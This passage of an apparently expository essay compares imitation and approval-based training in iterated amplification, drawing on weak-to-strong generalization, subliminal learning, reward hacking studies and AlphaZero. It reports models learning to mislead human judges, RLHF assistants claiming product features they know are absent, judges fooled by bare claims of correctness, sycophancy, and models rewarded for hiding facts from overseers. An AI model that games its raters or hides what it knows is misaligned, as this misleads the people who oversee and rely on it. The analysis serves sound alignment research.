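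Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players make different blunders.

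Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. A vote among players won't supply an understanding that none of them has. The chess result shows that imitation can filter out the players' random mistakes, not that it can add knowledge they lacked. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert.

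Removing noise could still matter a great deal in amplification, where errors otherwise accumulate. Suppose H adds two numbers correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. A tree that sums eight numbers needs seven correct additions, which it gets about 48 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator that samples from H's distribution of answers does no better. If M instead gives its most likely answer in every round, H always receives correct sums for the two halves, and M's final answer is always correct. More imitation training keeps this advantage because it improves M's estimate of which answer is most likely.

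This M no longer answers exactly as HCH does, but the tree could do nearly as well by voting. If five copies of H do each addition and the tree uses the majority answer, the total is right about 94 per cent of the time, though this takes 35 additions instead of seven. Voting can't help with the H who always takes 5 + 9 to be 13, since all the copies make the same mistake.

Voting can also suppress an insight. Suppose one copy of Hugh in a hundred sees which three lemmas would prove a conjecture, and the others all suggest the same dead end. A model that always gives its most likely answer will suggest the dead end. A tree can keep the insight if Hugh recognises good ideas. If 300 copies try independently, at least one has the idea about 95 per cent of the time, and Hugh can look through their suggestions to find it.

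### Combining what different people know

HCH consists of copies of one person, so they all have the same knowledge and the same gaps. A model trained on data from many different people has more knowledge to combine. To measure how much more, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of people, places and other entities, and simulated experts who each knew part of it. They trained language models on paragraphs written by these experts, then asked the models about the facts.

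In the first experiment, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 such experts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Here the model combined knowledge that was already spread among the experts.

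The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows that the capital of Velmora is Tarn, and another knows that the mayor of Tarn is Ina Brock. Neither can name the mayor of Velmora's capital. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts, which it learned almost perfectly. They added 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge.

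| Method | Correct answers to two-step questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple statistics of the data | 20% |
| Model, standard training | 34% |
| Model, more varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Model that writes out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

No expert knew these answers, so this result is closer to new knowledge than the chess result is. But a tree whose members could consult the experts would need only two subquestions, one about the capital and one about its mayor. The model does best when it writes out the same two steps. The experiment therefore shows that a model can surpass each of its sources, but not that it can surpass what they could work out together. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which is closer to what the Ramanujan example requires.

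The advantage also depends on the experts never having answered these two-step questions. If the training data had included their attempts, a perfect imitator would have learned to fail as they did. In amplification, H tries to answer every kind of question people care about, so the target includes answers to most of the questions that a model might otherwise answer better by combining facts itself.

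### Knowledge from earlier training

Language models are first trained on human writing, a stage called pretraining, so they do not learn only from the answers they later imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) reports experiments at OpenAI that measured how much pretrained knowledge survives when a stronger model learns from a weaker one.

They first trained a small model on a task's correct answers and had it label new examples, often wrongly. A larger pretrained model, the student, then trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, and treated its accuracy as the most the student could achieve. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

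(student − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap. A student that exactly reproduces the weak model's answers also scores 60, so it recovers none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

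These gains depend on the student failing to imitate its supervisor fully. Burns and colleagues say that with infinite training data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this in practice. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before the student had gone through the data even once. Stopping at the best moment, as judged by the correct answers, would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks. (It isn't a usable method, because people who need a weak supervisor don't have the correct answers.)

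A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the student should not be trained too much on weak labels. For one type of task, it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, which guarantees no improvement if they never disagree.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of other, smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least when training data are limited. This agrees with the account of compression above, in which a model copies mistakes only if it can learn their pattern. H's mistakes may be easier to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a good understanding of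 how people behave, so imitating a human supervisor, mistakes included, may be easier for those models than imitating a small model was for theirs.

Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels, reduced its imitation of errors. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. But this method is not pure imitation, since the training signal includes the student's own predictions.

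None of this taught the strong model anything new. Burns and colleagues say they aimed to get it to use what it already knows. They add that the models' pretraining data contained human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made that knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

The same thing could happen with translation. Suppose M has read a lot of French before amplification begins, while the people in the tree see only fragments of each scene and miss the sarcasm in *Bravo*. Early in training, M may still translate the word correctly because it can take in the whole scene. As M gets better at imitating the tree, it learns to make the same mistake. An actual model could therefore translate better than HCH, but only until its training was complete.

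Knowledge from pretraining can survive perfect imitation if H forwards the whole scene to M without reading it. As with the H who forwards every question, training then never replaces the knowledge already in M₀, the initial model. M₀ supplies the French, including any mistakes, and nobody in the scheme checks it.

### Knowledge that answers do not show

M can also know more than its answers reveal. Suppose M learns to predict an experienced doctor's judgments from patients' records. It may predict them better by estimating how ill each patient is and which signs the doctor will miss. Even if M becomes better than the doctor at estimating how ill patients are, it will still report the judgment it expects from her, including her mistakes. Asking M directly how ill a patient is won't reveal its better estimate if M has learned to answer that question as she would.

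Burns and colleagues mention that a model might output what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. Earlier theoretical work calls such a model a "human simulator". Further imitation training doesn't teach M to discard its better estimate, as long as the estimate helps it predict the doctor's answer. The training may even improve the estimate, but it also makes M more reliable at giving the doctor's answer instead.

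Their experiments roughly indicate how much knowledge can stay hidden. On the chatbot task, students recovered only about a tenth of the gap, although another copy of the same pretrained model closed all of it when trained on correct answers. Some of the remaining difference may be knowledge that the second copy gained from those answers. On many of the language tasks, however, the largest models did about as well after seeing five examples as after full training, which suggests that they already knew most of what they needed.

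In amplification, H can draw out some hidden knowledge by asking the right question, as Saunders suggested for the string search. This works only if M's training pushes it towards a correct answer to that question, as training on the results of earlier searches would. If the training answer comes from someone who doesn't know the correct one, M learns to answer as that person would.

Training can also change a model in ways that nobody could see in the training answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered one such effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. In a typical version, researchers instruct a model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then train another copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its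 favourite animal, this copy sometimes answers cats. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) extends the set-up to favourite actors and politicians, and to chess moves in place of numbers. It also compares each trained model with one trained on the outputs of a model that had no special instruction.

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, generated artificial lists that matched the teacher's number frequencies, without regard to the order of the numbers or the question. Training on these lists still transferred a substantial part of the preference. This result is consistent with the premise that M learns only from the answers it imitates, because the preference reached the student through the answers. But people reading the answers can't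 necessarily tell what a model will learn from them.

It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model gave "wolves" as its answer 8.9 per cent of the time before training and 50.4 per cent afterwards, but the latter figure fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed an opening instruction used throughout training.

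The amount of data also seems to matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more examples from the teacher make its hidden trait easier to detect in the student, so more imitation training may strengthen the effect in some set-ups. This is compatible with the findings of Nief and colleagues, who varied the size of the correction rather than the amount of data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

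The student gained no new knowledge when it picked up a preference for wolves, because it already knew what wolves were. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. In amplification, H gets help from an earlier version of M, so that version's preferences might pass to the next one through answers that look harmless to H. But the effect gives M no obvious way to acquire a person's tacit knowledge. A doctor, for example, shares no weights with M, and these experiments don't suggest that M could pick up her sense of who is seriously ill from her answers about something else.

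## Rewarding approved answers instead of imitating them

When M trains by imitation, it is penalised for any answer that differs from Amp(M)'s, even a better one. Approval-based amplification removes this penalty. H, with M's help, rates M's answers, and M trains to give whatever gets the highest rating. H then only has to recognise a good answer, and people can often recognise good answers they could not have produced. If H can recognise an insight that nobody in the tree would have had, M might learn to supply it.

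### Two ways to update the model

Write p(x | q) for the probability that M answers question q with x. The gradient ∇ log p(x | q) is the direction in which to move M's weights to make x more likely, and η is a small step size. In imitative amplification, Amp(M) answers q with some answer a, and M's weights move by

η ∇ log p(a | q).

In approval-based amplification, M draws an answer x of its own, and Amp(M) gives it a rating r(x). REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning, then moves the weights by

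η r(x) ∇ log p(x | q).

An answer rated 9 gets three times the weight of one rated 3. Averaged over many draws, these steps raise M's expected rating. In practice, one subtracts a baseline, roughly M's average rating, from r(x), so that answers rated above the baseline become more likely and those rated below it less likely.

Suppose M is asked how a city can serve night-shift workers while crews repair its railway at night. M can give three answers, and H, answering with M's help, would suggest a night bus. M keeps one score for each answer, and the softmax, a standard formula, turns these scores into probabilities. M's average rating is 4.3, and the last two columns give the average change in each score before multiplying by η.

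| Answer | M's probability | Rating | Change from imitation | Change from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell riders to take taxis | 50% | 2 | −0.50 | −1.15 |
| Add a night bus | 30% | 5 | +0.70 | +0.21 |
| Run trains on one track while crews repair the other | 20% | 9 | −0.20 | +0.94 |

H didn't think of the single-track plan but likes it on seeing it, so imitation makes the model less likely to suggest it and reward makes the model more likely to. If training continues, the imitator always suggests the night bus, while the reward-trained model always suggests the single track.

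Christiano explains in the comments on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. Another commenter, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah, describes how this would work when M writes an answer one word at a time. Each word is an action with zero reward, and the action that ends the answer receives H's rating of the whole answer as its reward.

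### When exact imitation is impossible

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* gives a reason, unrelated to insight, to prefer reward over imitation. In its example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over exactly as the person does.

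A robot that always fails matches the person 5 per cent of the time, while one that always stacks the blocks slowly never does, because the person never stacks slowly. By this measure, and by several others that Christiano considers natural, the best imitation is to fail every time.

Throughout amplification, M may be unable to copy its target exactly, like the robot, because Amp(M) does more work on a question than M can do in one pass. An approximate copy may lose what made the original useful. Christiano's fallback is to train the robot to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A sensible rater would give slow stacking a high score. This kind of reward brings M closer to a target it can't copy exactly, without requiring it to go beyond that target.

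### The tree that approval training leads to

If every round of approval training were perfect, each model would satisfy

Mₙ₊₁(q) = the answer that Amp(Mₙ) rates highest for q.

With imitation, one can replace each call to M with another copy of H until only people are left. That substitution doesn't work when M is rewarded for approved answers, because M then gives whichever possible string H would rate highest, rather than something a person would have said. To rate the single-track plan, H might ask an earlier model whether one track can carry the trains. That model's reply is in turn whichever one an H helped by a still earlier model would have rated highest, and it may not be true.

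Hubinger says the limit is a tree of people interspersed with models that maximise approval, which in general is not HCH. He thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe because, unlike HCH, which contains only people, it contains many models that each maximise the approval of a different subtree and whose behaviour is hard to predict. The training also directly rewards M for fooling H, which could make M more likely to hide facts or to obscure its own workings when H inspects it. But Hubinger allows that the training could instead reduce this risk if M learns to give more helpful information and so makes H a better inspector.

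### Whether HCH could find the same answers by searching

Saunders, who wrote the post as William_S, claims that reward does not change which tasks amplification can perform if computation is unlimited. He describes an imitation update that includes a search. It starts with M's answer, samples other possible answers, and trains M to give the one Amp(M) rates highest. With enough samples and perfect distillation, M learns the highest-rated possible answer, and REINFORCE leads to the same answer.

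Dai didn't see why an imitator should look for the highest-rated answer. If H searches only a little, perhaps because a wide search seems unsafe, imitation should reproduce the answer H gives. Shah agreed, and said that both of Saunders's updates are reinforcement learning. Replacing Amp(M)'s rating with any other reward function turns the supposed imitation update into an ordinary reinforcement learning method that combines random search with gradient steps. Shah said that imitating Amp(M) would mean collecting its answers to many questions and training M on them.

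Saunders replied that he meant an H who is free to do anything, including searching through all possible answers for the one with the highest rating. Imitation permits this by default. One could tell H to do only limited searches, but somebody would have to work out which limited searches are safe, and it might be hard to keep the system capable.

Dai and Shah are right that Saunders's update uses a reward, but his point about H holds whatever the update is called. A tree of people can find the highest-rated answer by comparing answers in pairs and keeping the winner of each pair until one is left. A model that imitates this tree perfectly gives that answer without receiving a reward. In practice, this H decides when and how widely to search, whereas reward training searches on every question.

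Hubinger thinks that approval-maximising models might come up with ideas, considerations or arguments that no human would ever have produced. This doesn't contradict Saunders if computation is unlimited, because searching every possible string eventually reaches every idea that anyone could write down. But one of Saunders's examples is a question whose answer has fewer than 100 characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible answers, too many for any tree of people to search. With a realistic amount of computation, reward can help only if M learns where the good answers are.

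### Finding one answer in a million

A smaller problem allows an exact comparison of the two signals. Suppose every question has 2²⁰ possible answers (1,048,576) and only one is right. H can tell whether an answer is right but has time to check only 1,000. By checking at random, H finds the right one about 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise reports failure. H's answers to ten million training questions would include about 9,500 right ones, and the rest would be reports of failure. A perfect imitator fails as often as H does. Making M give its most likely answer, which helped the chess models, makes things worse here, because M would then always report failure.

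When M is trained by reward, it guesses an answer and H checks it. At first M is right about once in a million guesses, so the same ten billion checks again produce about 9,500 successes. Each success makes M more likely to give the answer that earned it. Suppose the 20 binary digits of the right answer depend on the question in a way that a network can learn but nobody can state. Once M can predict ten of the digits, 1,024 candidates remain and M is right about once in a thousand guesses. Because successes are more frequent, M learns the other digits faster. It may end up answering almost every question right away, using a pattern that no person in the tree knows.

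If the right answers had been set by coin tosses, M would have no pattern to learn. It could memorise the answers it had found, but on a new question it would still guess right only once in a million tries, so it would do worse than H, who can make 1,000 checks. A tree of 1,049 people, each making 1,000 checks, would always find the answer. Reward has an advantage over searching only if what M learns from one question helps it answer the next.

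One could instead train M to imitate only H's 9,500 successes. M would learn the same pattern, but this is already a form of reward, with a weight of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. More generally, the policy gradient in reinforcement learning is the gradient of ordinary imitation, with each response weighted by its reward (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

Even pure imitation might solve the problem if H uses M well. Suppose H guesses at random after a failed search instead of reporting failure. A perfect imitator then gives the right answer about 0.1 per cent of the time, a thousand times as often as chance. In the next round, H draws 1,000 guesses from M, checks them all and finds the right answer over 60 per cent of the time. This supports Saunders, but M must pick up a very faint signal, because 999 of every 1,000 answers in the first round's data are random guesses.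 With reward, M can learn from only the successes.

### What the overseer can recognise

Rewarding approved answers removes the limit that imitation places on M's answers but introduces another. M can learn an answer only if it comes across that answer during training and H, with M's help, can tell that the answer is good.

When checking answers is much easier than producing them, rewarding approval can set a far higher limit on what M can know than imitation does. Hugh may never think of the three lemmas that would prove his conjecture, but if M suggests them, he may see at once that they are enough and send each one off for proof. The same applies to identities from an AI prover that thinks like Ramanujan, provided the tree can prove them. Hubinger says that if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, approval-based amplification should be the more capable scheme.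 Training could also take less human effort, since H only has to rate answers, not write them. But he notes that automatic comparison by a powerful language model might give imitation a rich training signal too.

Tacit knowledge can reach M through ratings as well. A reader who could never translate a novel may still notice that one version of a sentence sounds more like the narrator than another, and can rate it higher without being able to say why. From such ratings, M can gradually learn to write sentences that H would recognize as better but couldn't write.

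This works only if H sees enough to judge. In the scene where somebody sarcastically says *Bravo*, someone who reads the whole scene would probably prefer "Now look what you've done" to "Well done". A worker who sees only a few words can't tell which is better and may well prefer the literal version. If M had learned about sarcasm from earlier reading, approval training could teach it to stop using that knowledge, just as imitation could. Similarly, in the doctor's case, if M warns that a patient is seriously ill and the people in the tree can't see why, M gets a high rating only if they have some other reason to trust it, such as a good record on past patients.

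However, H can recognise more as M gets better at helping. Saunders had wondered how learning to choose good moves in a video game could make the system better at judging them. He suggests that, before rating a move, H ask M for the most useful information about its consequences. M can be trained to maximise H's rating of how useful that information was, so M gets better at helping H judge moves, and H's ratings of them improve. In the same way, he says, the system could learn to break problems down better than the people who first demonstrated how. An M that suggests subquestions no one would have thought to ask weakens the third premise, because the steps open to the tree no longer depend only on what H can think of.

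M also has to find the answer before anyone can approve it. If the answers had 100 binary digits instead of 20 and only the right one earned any reward, M would need about 40 trillion years to try them all at a billion guesses a second. H can make the search easier by giving partial credit to answers that look promising. But this helps only if H can tell a promising start from a useless one, so M is again limited by what H can recognise.

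### Answers that win approval without being right

Suppose H's check is no longer perfect and passes one wrong answer in 10,000. Of the 1,048,575 wrong answers, about 105 then pass, and M gets the same reward for any of these as for the right one. If M settles on one of the passing answers at random, it is right less than 1 per cent of the time, yet H approves every answer it gives. The check is much less reliable when M searches for anything that will pass it than when H searches alone. With 1,000 checks, H alone accepts a wrong answer on only about 10 per cent of questions and usually admits failure.

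*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer y as

J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + ε,

where r is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's biases (towards long or flattering answers, for example) and ε is random noise. Training can raise J by raising either r or B. Reward hacking is training that does the latter, and it is easiest to see when a judge's score goes up while some independent measure of quality does not.

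The best-known experiment with human judges is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings, then training a language model to score well on it. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In another, people had ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also accepted wrong answers more often. With a reward model based on general chatbot ratings, they accepted 70.2 per cent of the wrong answers about the passages, up from 46.7 per cent before the training.

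A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these results. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

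This flaw is relevant to amplification because a reward model that sees an argument but not the passage is in much the same position as a low-bandwidth overseer, and it could reward plausible arguments rather than correct ones. But such an overseer does not always produce a misleading model. When Chandna and colleagues hid the passage again but kept the newer language model, they no longer saw reward rise as accuracy fell, although accuracy stayed close to chance.

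Training on user satisfaction provides clearer evidence. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants built on open language models. In different cases, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, knew that the product lacked it, or had no information either way. The table shows how often one of the models claimed that the product had the feature.

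| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. M can therefore know more than its answers show under reward as well as under imitation. Reward trains it to withhold what it knows when H would prefer a different answer, whereas imitation trains it to do so when H would make a mistake.

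In many newer experiments the judge is a language model, as it would often be in amplification. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports five runs in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic word problems while acting as its own judge. In three of them, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed near 24 per cent. A different judge model regraded the answers from two of these three runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose over training from about 35 to over 60 per cent.

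A model can sometimes get an answer approved just by stating that the answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to do this when a judge scored them against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Stricter regrading cut the average score from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight of a model's answers got full marks on 41 per cent of the questions. If every answer to a question gets the same rating, none is above the baseline, and M can't learn anything more from the ratings.

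A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared the answers as wholes. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised padding, irrelevance or factual drift. This resembles the problem of splitting a scene into fragments, because a rubric breaks the question "Is this a good answer?" into explicit subquestions. When the judges compared whole answers, they took into account something the subquestions didn't cover. An H who rates answers by combining many small verdicts may miss it too.

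### Making approval harder to game

In the comments on his post, Dai asked Saunders whether long training would eventually produce an answer that exploits a flaw in the overseer, and whether REINFORCE would then make that answer more and more likely. Saunders agreed that this could happen and thought imitative amplification had the same problem. He hoped the overseer could put more computation into each rating as M tried more answers, so that it never accepted a bad one. He thought it might also be possible to make the overseer so cautious that it rejects many good answers to avoid accepting bad ones. He admitted that neither idea had been worked out.

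Such an overseer's error rate has to fall as the space M can search grows, and the one-in-a-million example shows how quickly. If H's check passed one in 100 million wrong answers instead of one in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of questions would have any wrong answer that passes. But if answers had 40 binary digits instead of 20, that same check would pass about 11,000 wrong answers per question.

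Better judges seem to help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judge models showed severe reward hacking. Models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also got increasingly high scores from a stronger judge, which did not supply their training rewards. But the stronger judge is a language model too, and the arithmetic experiment found that an answer that fools one judge can fool another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a widening gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores as a sign that the model is probably learning to please the weaker judge. The paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

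Another approach is to limit how hard M pursues approval. Dai suggested quantilising, which means choosing at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of the answers that a trusted source would give, instead of always taking the best. If the source gives a deceptive answer once in a million times, a quantiliser that uses the top 1 per cent gives one at most once in 10,000. But the same limit applies to a brilliant answer that the source gives once in a million times. Hubinger describes a related option, in which M is trained for reward but must stay within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether that is safe depends on how one measures the distance, and on whether HCH stays safe under small changes.

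People can correct directly for a bias they already know about. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse models that agree with whatever a user seems to believe. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases this tendency if the original model's agreeing answers get a higher average reward than its other answers, so people can check for the problem before training begins. They also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, which is a penalty for agreeing. But somebody has to notice the bias first, so this approach would miss a new kind of clever false argument.

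Approval can also mean closeness to H's own answer, as in the complexity proofs. H answers the question before seeing M's answer, then rates how close M's answer is. M then learns to imitate H, and Hubinger notes that the limit is again HCH. Rating closeness removes the reward for a persuasive answer that differs from H's, but it also removes the reward for a better one, so M would be rewarded less for the single-track plan than for the night bus. H still has to read M's answer to compare the two, so M might gain by persuading H that they are closer than they are.

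*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests nearly this design, with a judge that solves each problem before looking at the model's solution. In the three runs that used this judge, it accepted only about 0.5 per cent of the wrong answers, and its pass rate stayed very close to the true share of correct answers. The judge stopped the gaming, but that did not by itself make the model reliably better at arithmetic. The share of correct answers fell slightly in two runs and rose slightly in the third.

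This defence is reasonable when M only needs to reproduce something H can already do, as in the block-stacking example. It defeats the purpose of approval if the aim is to get ideas that H would not have had. To get those ideas, H has to rate some unexpected answers highly, so safety depends at least partly on H's ability to tell good ones from misleading ones.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, in which M is trained to score well on a reward model that predicts H's ratings, applies the same idea to longer tasks. Like approval-based amplification, it needs only feedback from H, not demonstrations. Hubinger describes its limit as a similar tree of people and models. M can exploit mistakes in the reward model as well as mistakes by H.

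The approval scheme rates each of M's answers separately, so M has no incentive to plan beyond the current one. A reward model can score a whole course of action, so M can learn a long-term strategy whose early steps would not have won approval. In the transit example, M might recommend an unpopular year of closures that leads to a much better railway. Hubinger considers this a possible advantage over approval-based amplification, but also a source of danger. If the models in the tree have different goals for its final output, they might compete for control of the tree, which could make it less safe and less capable.

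## Learning from outcomes and from data outside the tree

Training on approval lets M go beyond what H would have said, but only as far as H, with M's help, can recognise a good answer. Some signals, such as whether a chess game ends in checkmate or a patient recovers, don't depend on anyone's recognition. A hospital's archive may also contain a pattern that no doctor has noticed, because nobody has read more than a small part of it. Both kinds of information come from outside the tree, so a scheme that uses them no longer satisfies the argument's fourth premise, that M gets knowledge only from the answers it imitates.

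### How AlphaZero learns from results

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each legal move a and an estimate v of the game's result. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

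Before each move, AlphaZero searches through many simulated continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the search has rarely tried, that the network considers probable, and that have led to positions with a high v. Promising moves attract more visits, and the share of visits each one receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero draws the moves of both players from π until the game ends and the rules determine the result g. For every position in the game, training then lowers

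(g − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the legal moves and the last term only discourages large weights θ.

Suppose that in some position the network gives move A a probability of 70 per cent and move B 30 per cent, and that v is 0.2, a slight advantage. The search finds that B leads to better positions and gives it 75 per cent of the visits. AlphaZero plays B and eventually loses.

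The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards 25 and 75 per cent, so next time the network will favour B without searching. This is distillation, since the network imitates what it could do with many calls to itself. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and it pulls v down. A later search will rate similar positions lower and may return to A. The result therefore affects the choice of moves indirectly, by correcting the estimates that guide the search.

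Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. During training it discovered the 12 openings most popular with human players. The network's estimate of a position is a little like the doctor's sense that a patient is seriously ill, because it comes at once and without reasons, but no person involved in the training had such a sense of the positions.

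### The same loop with another source of knowledge

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano treats AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as a demonstration that his own scheme could work. The network corresponds to M, and the search corresponds to H answering with M's help. He later told Dai that if H carries out an exponential search in the amplification step, amplification is structurally identical to reinforcement learning. He wanted to change the method of improvement. He wrote that using this kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might.

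AlphaGo Zero's training loop has the same structure as amplification's, but its games also have a winner. One commenter on the essay points out that this keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. A respondent agrees that it makes AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another commenter asks whether amplification isn't grounded too, since H must at some point answer without any model to consult. The reply is that this is true of the training data, but a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random.

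If H forwards every question to the model, training never corrects a model that always answers "seven". But if a network is trained on game outcomes and always predicts a win, it has a squared error of (−1 − 1)² = 4 each time it loses.

How far learning from outcomes can raise the ceiling on answers depends on whether anyone could have calculated those outcomes. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, so an unlimited tree of people who know only the rules could calculate it, much as they could evaluate the formula with three variables. AlphaZero therefore learns nothing from its games that such a tree couldn't compute. With any realistic amount of computation, however, learning from games saves so much work that it makes the difference between poor play and play that no person can match.

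Mathematical proof is similar. A program can check every line of a formal proof, so a model that trains on the program's verdicts can earn its reward with an argument that no mathematician would have thought promising. The Ramanujan-like prover could learn in this way, and H would not need to share its intuitions. (The check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.)

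A tree cannot work out by calculation alone how past patients fared or how French speakers use a word. Data about these things can raise the limit on what a model can know, even when the tree's budget is unlimited. But real-world outcomes arrive more slowly than the result of a game and are harder to interpret. If the doctor warns that a patient is seriously ill, her colleagues treat him at once, and he recovers, a model that learns only from recoveries may learn to treat the warning as a mistake.

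M can learn from outcomes even through pure imitation, if H is allowed to look them up. If H runs a program's tests before judging it, or checks what happened to similar patients, H's answers depend on the results, and M learns to give those answers. M still can't do better than the tree of people it imitates, but those people may know much more when they can run tests and look up records.

### Adding an outcome reward to imitation

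Hubinger describes a scheme that trains M on both signals at once. H acts in some environment, such as a simulated business or a debate, while consulting M, and receives a reward for how well things go. If L is M's imitation loss and R is the reward that Amp(M) earns, M trains to minimise

αL − βR,

where α and β set the weight of each signal. (Hubinger adds a third term, which penalises M for behaviour that Amp(M) considers likely to be catastrophic.)

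The limit depends on how the weights change towards the end of training. If β falls to zero, the limit is HCH. If α falls to zero, the limit is whatever behaviour does best in the environment. Hubinger expects that people would usually want to finish with imitation, because it is much easier to understand what HCH would do.

The weights can also stay fixed. Suppose that in a certain kind of medical case HCH always advises waiting, although treating the patient at once always turns out better. H follows M's advice and earns a reward of 1 for treating and 0 for waiting. If M advises treatment with probability x, the imitation loss is −log(1 − x) and the expected reward is x, so training minimises
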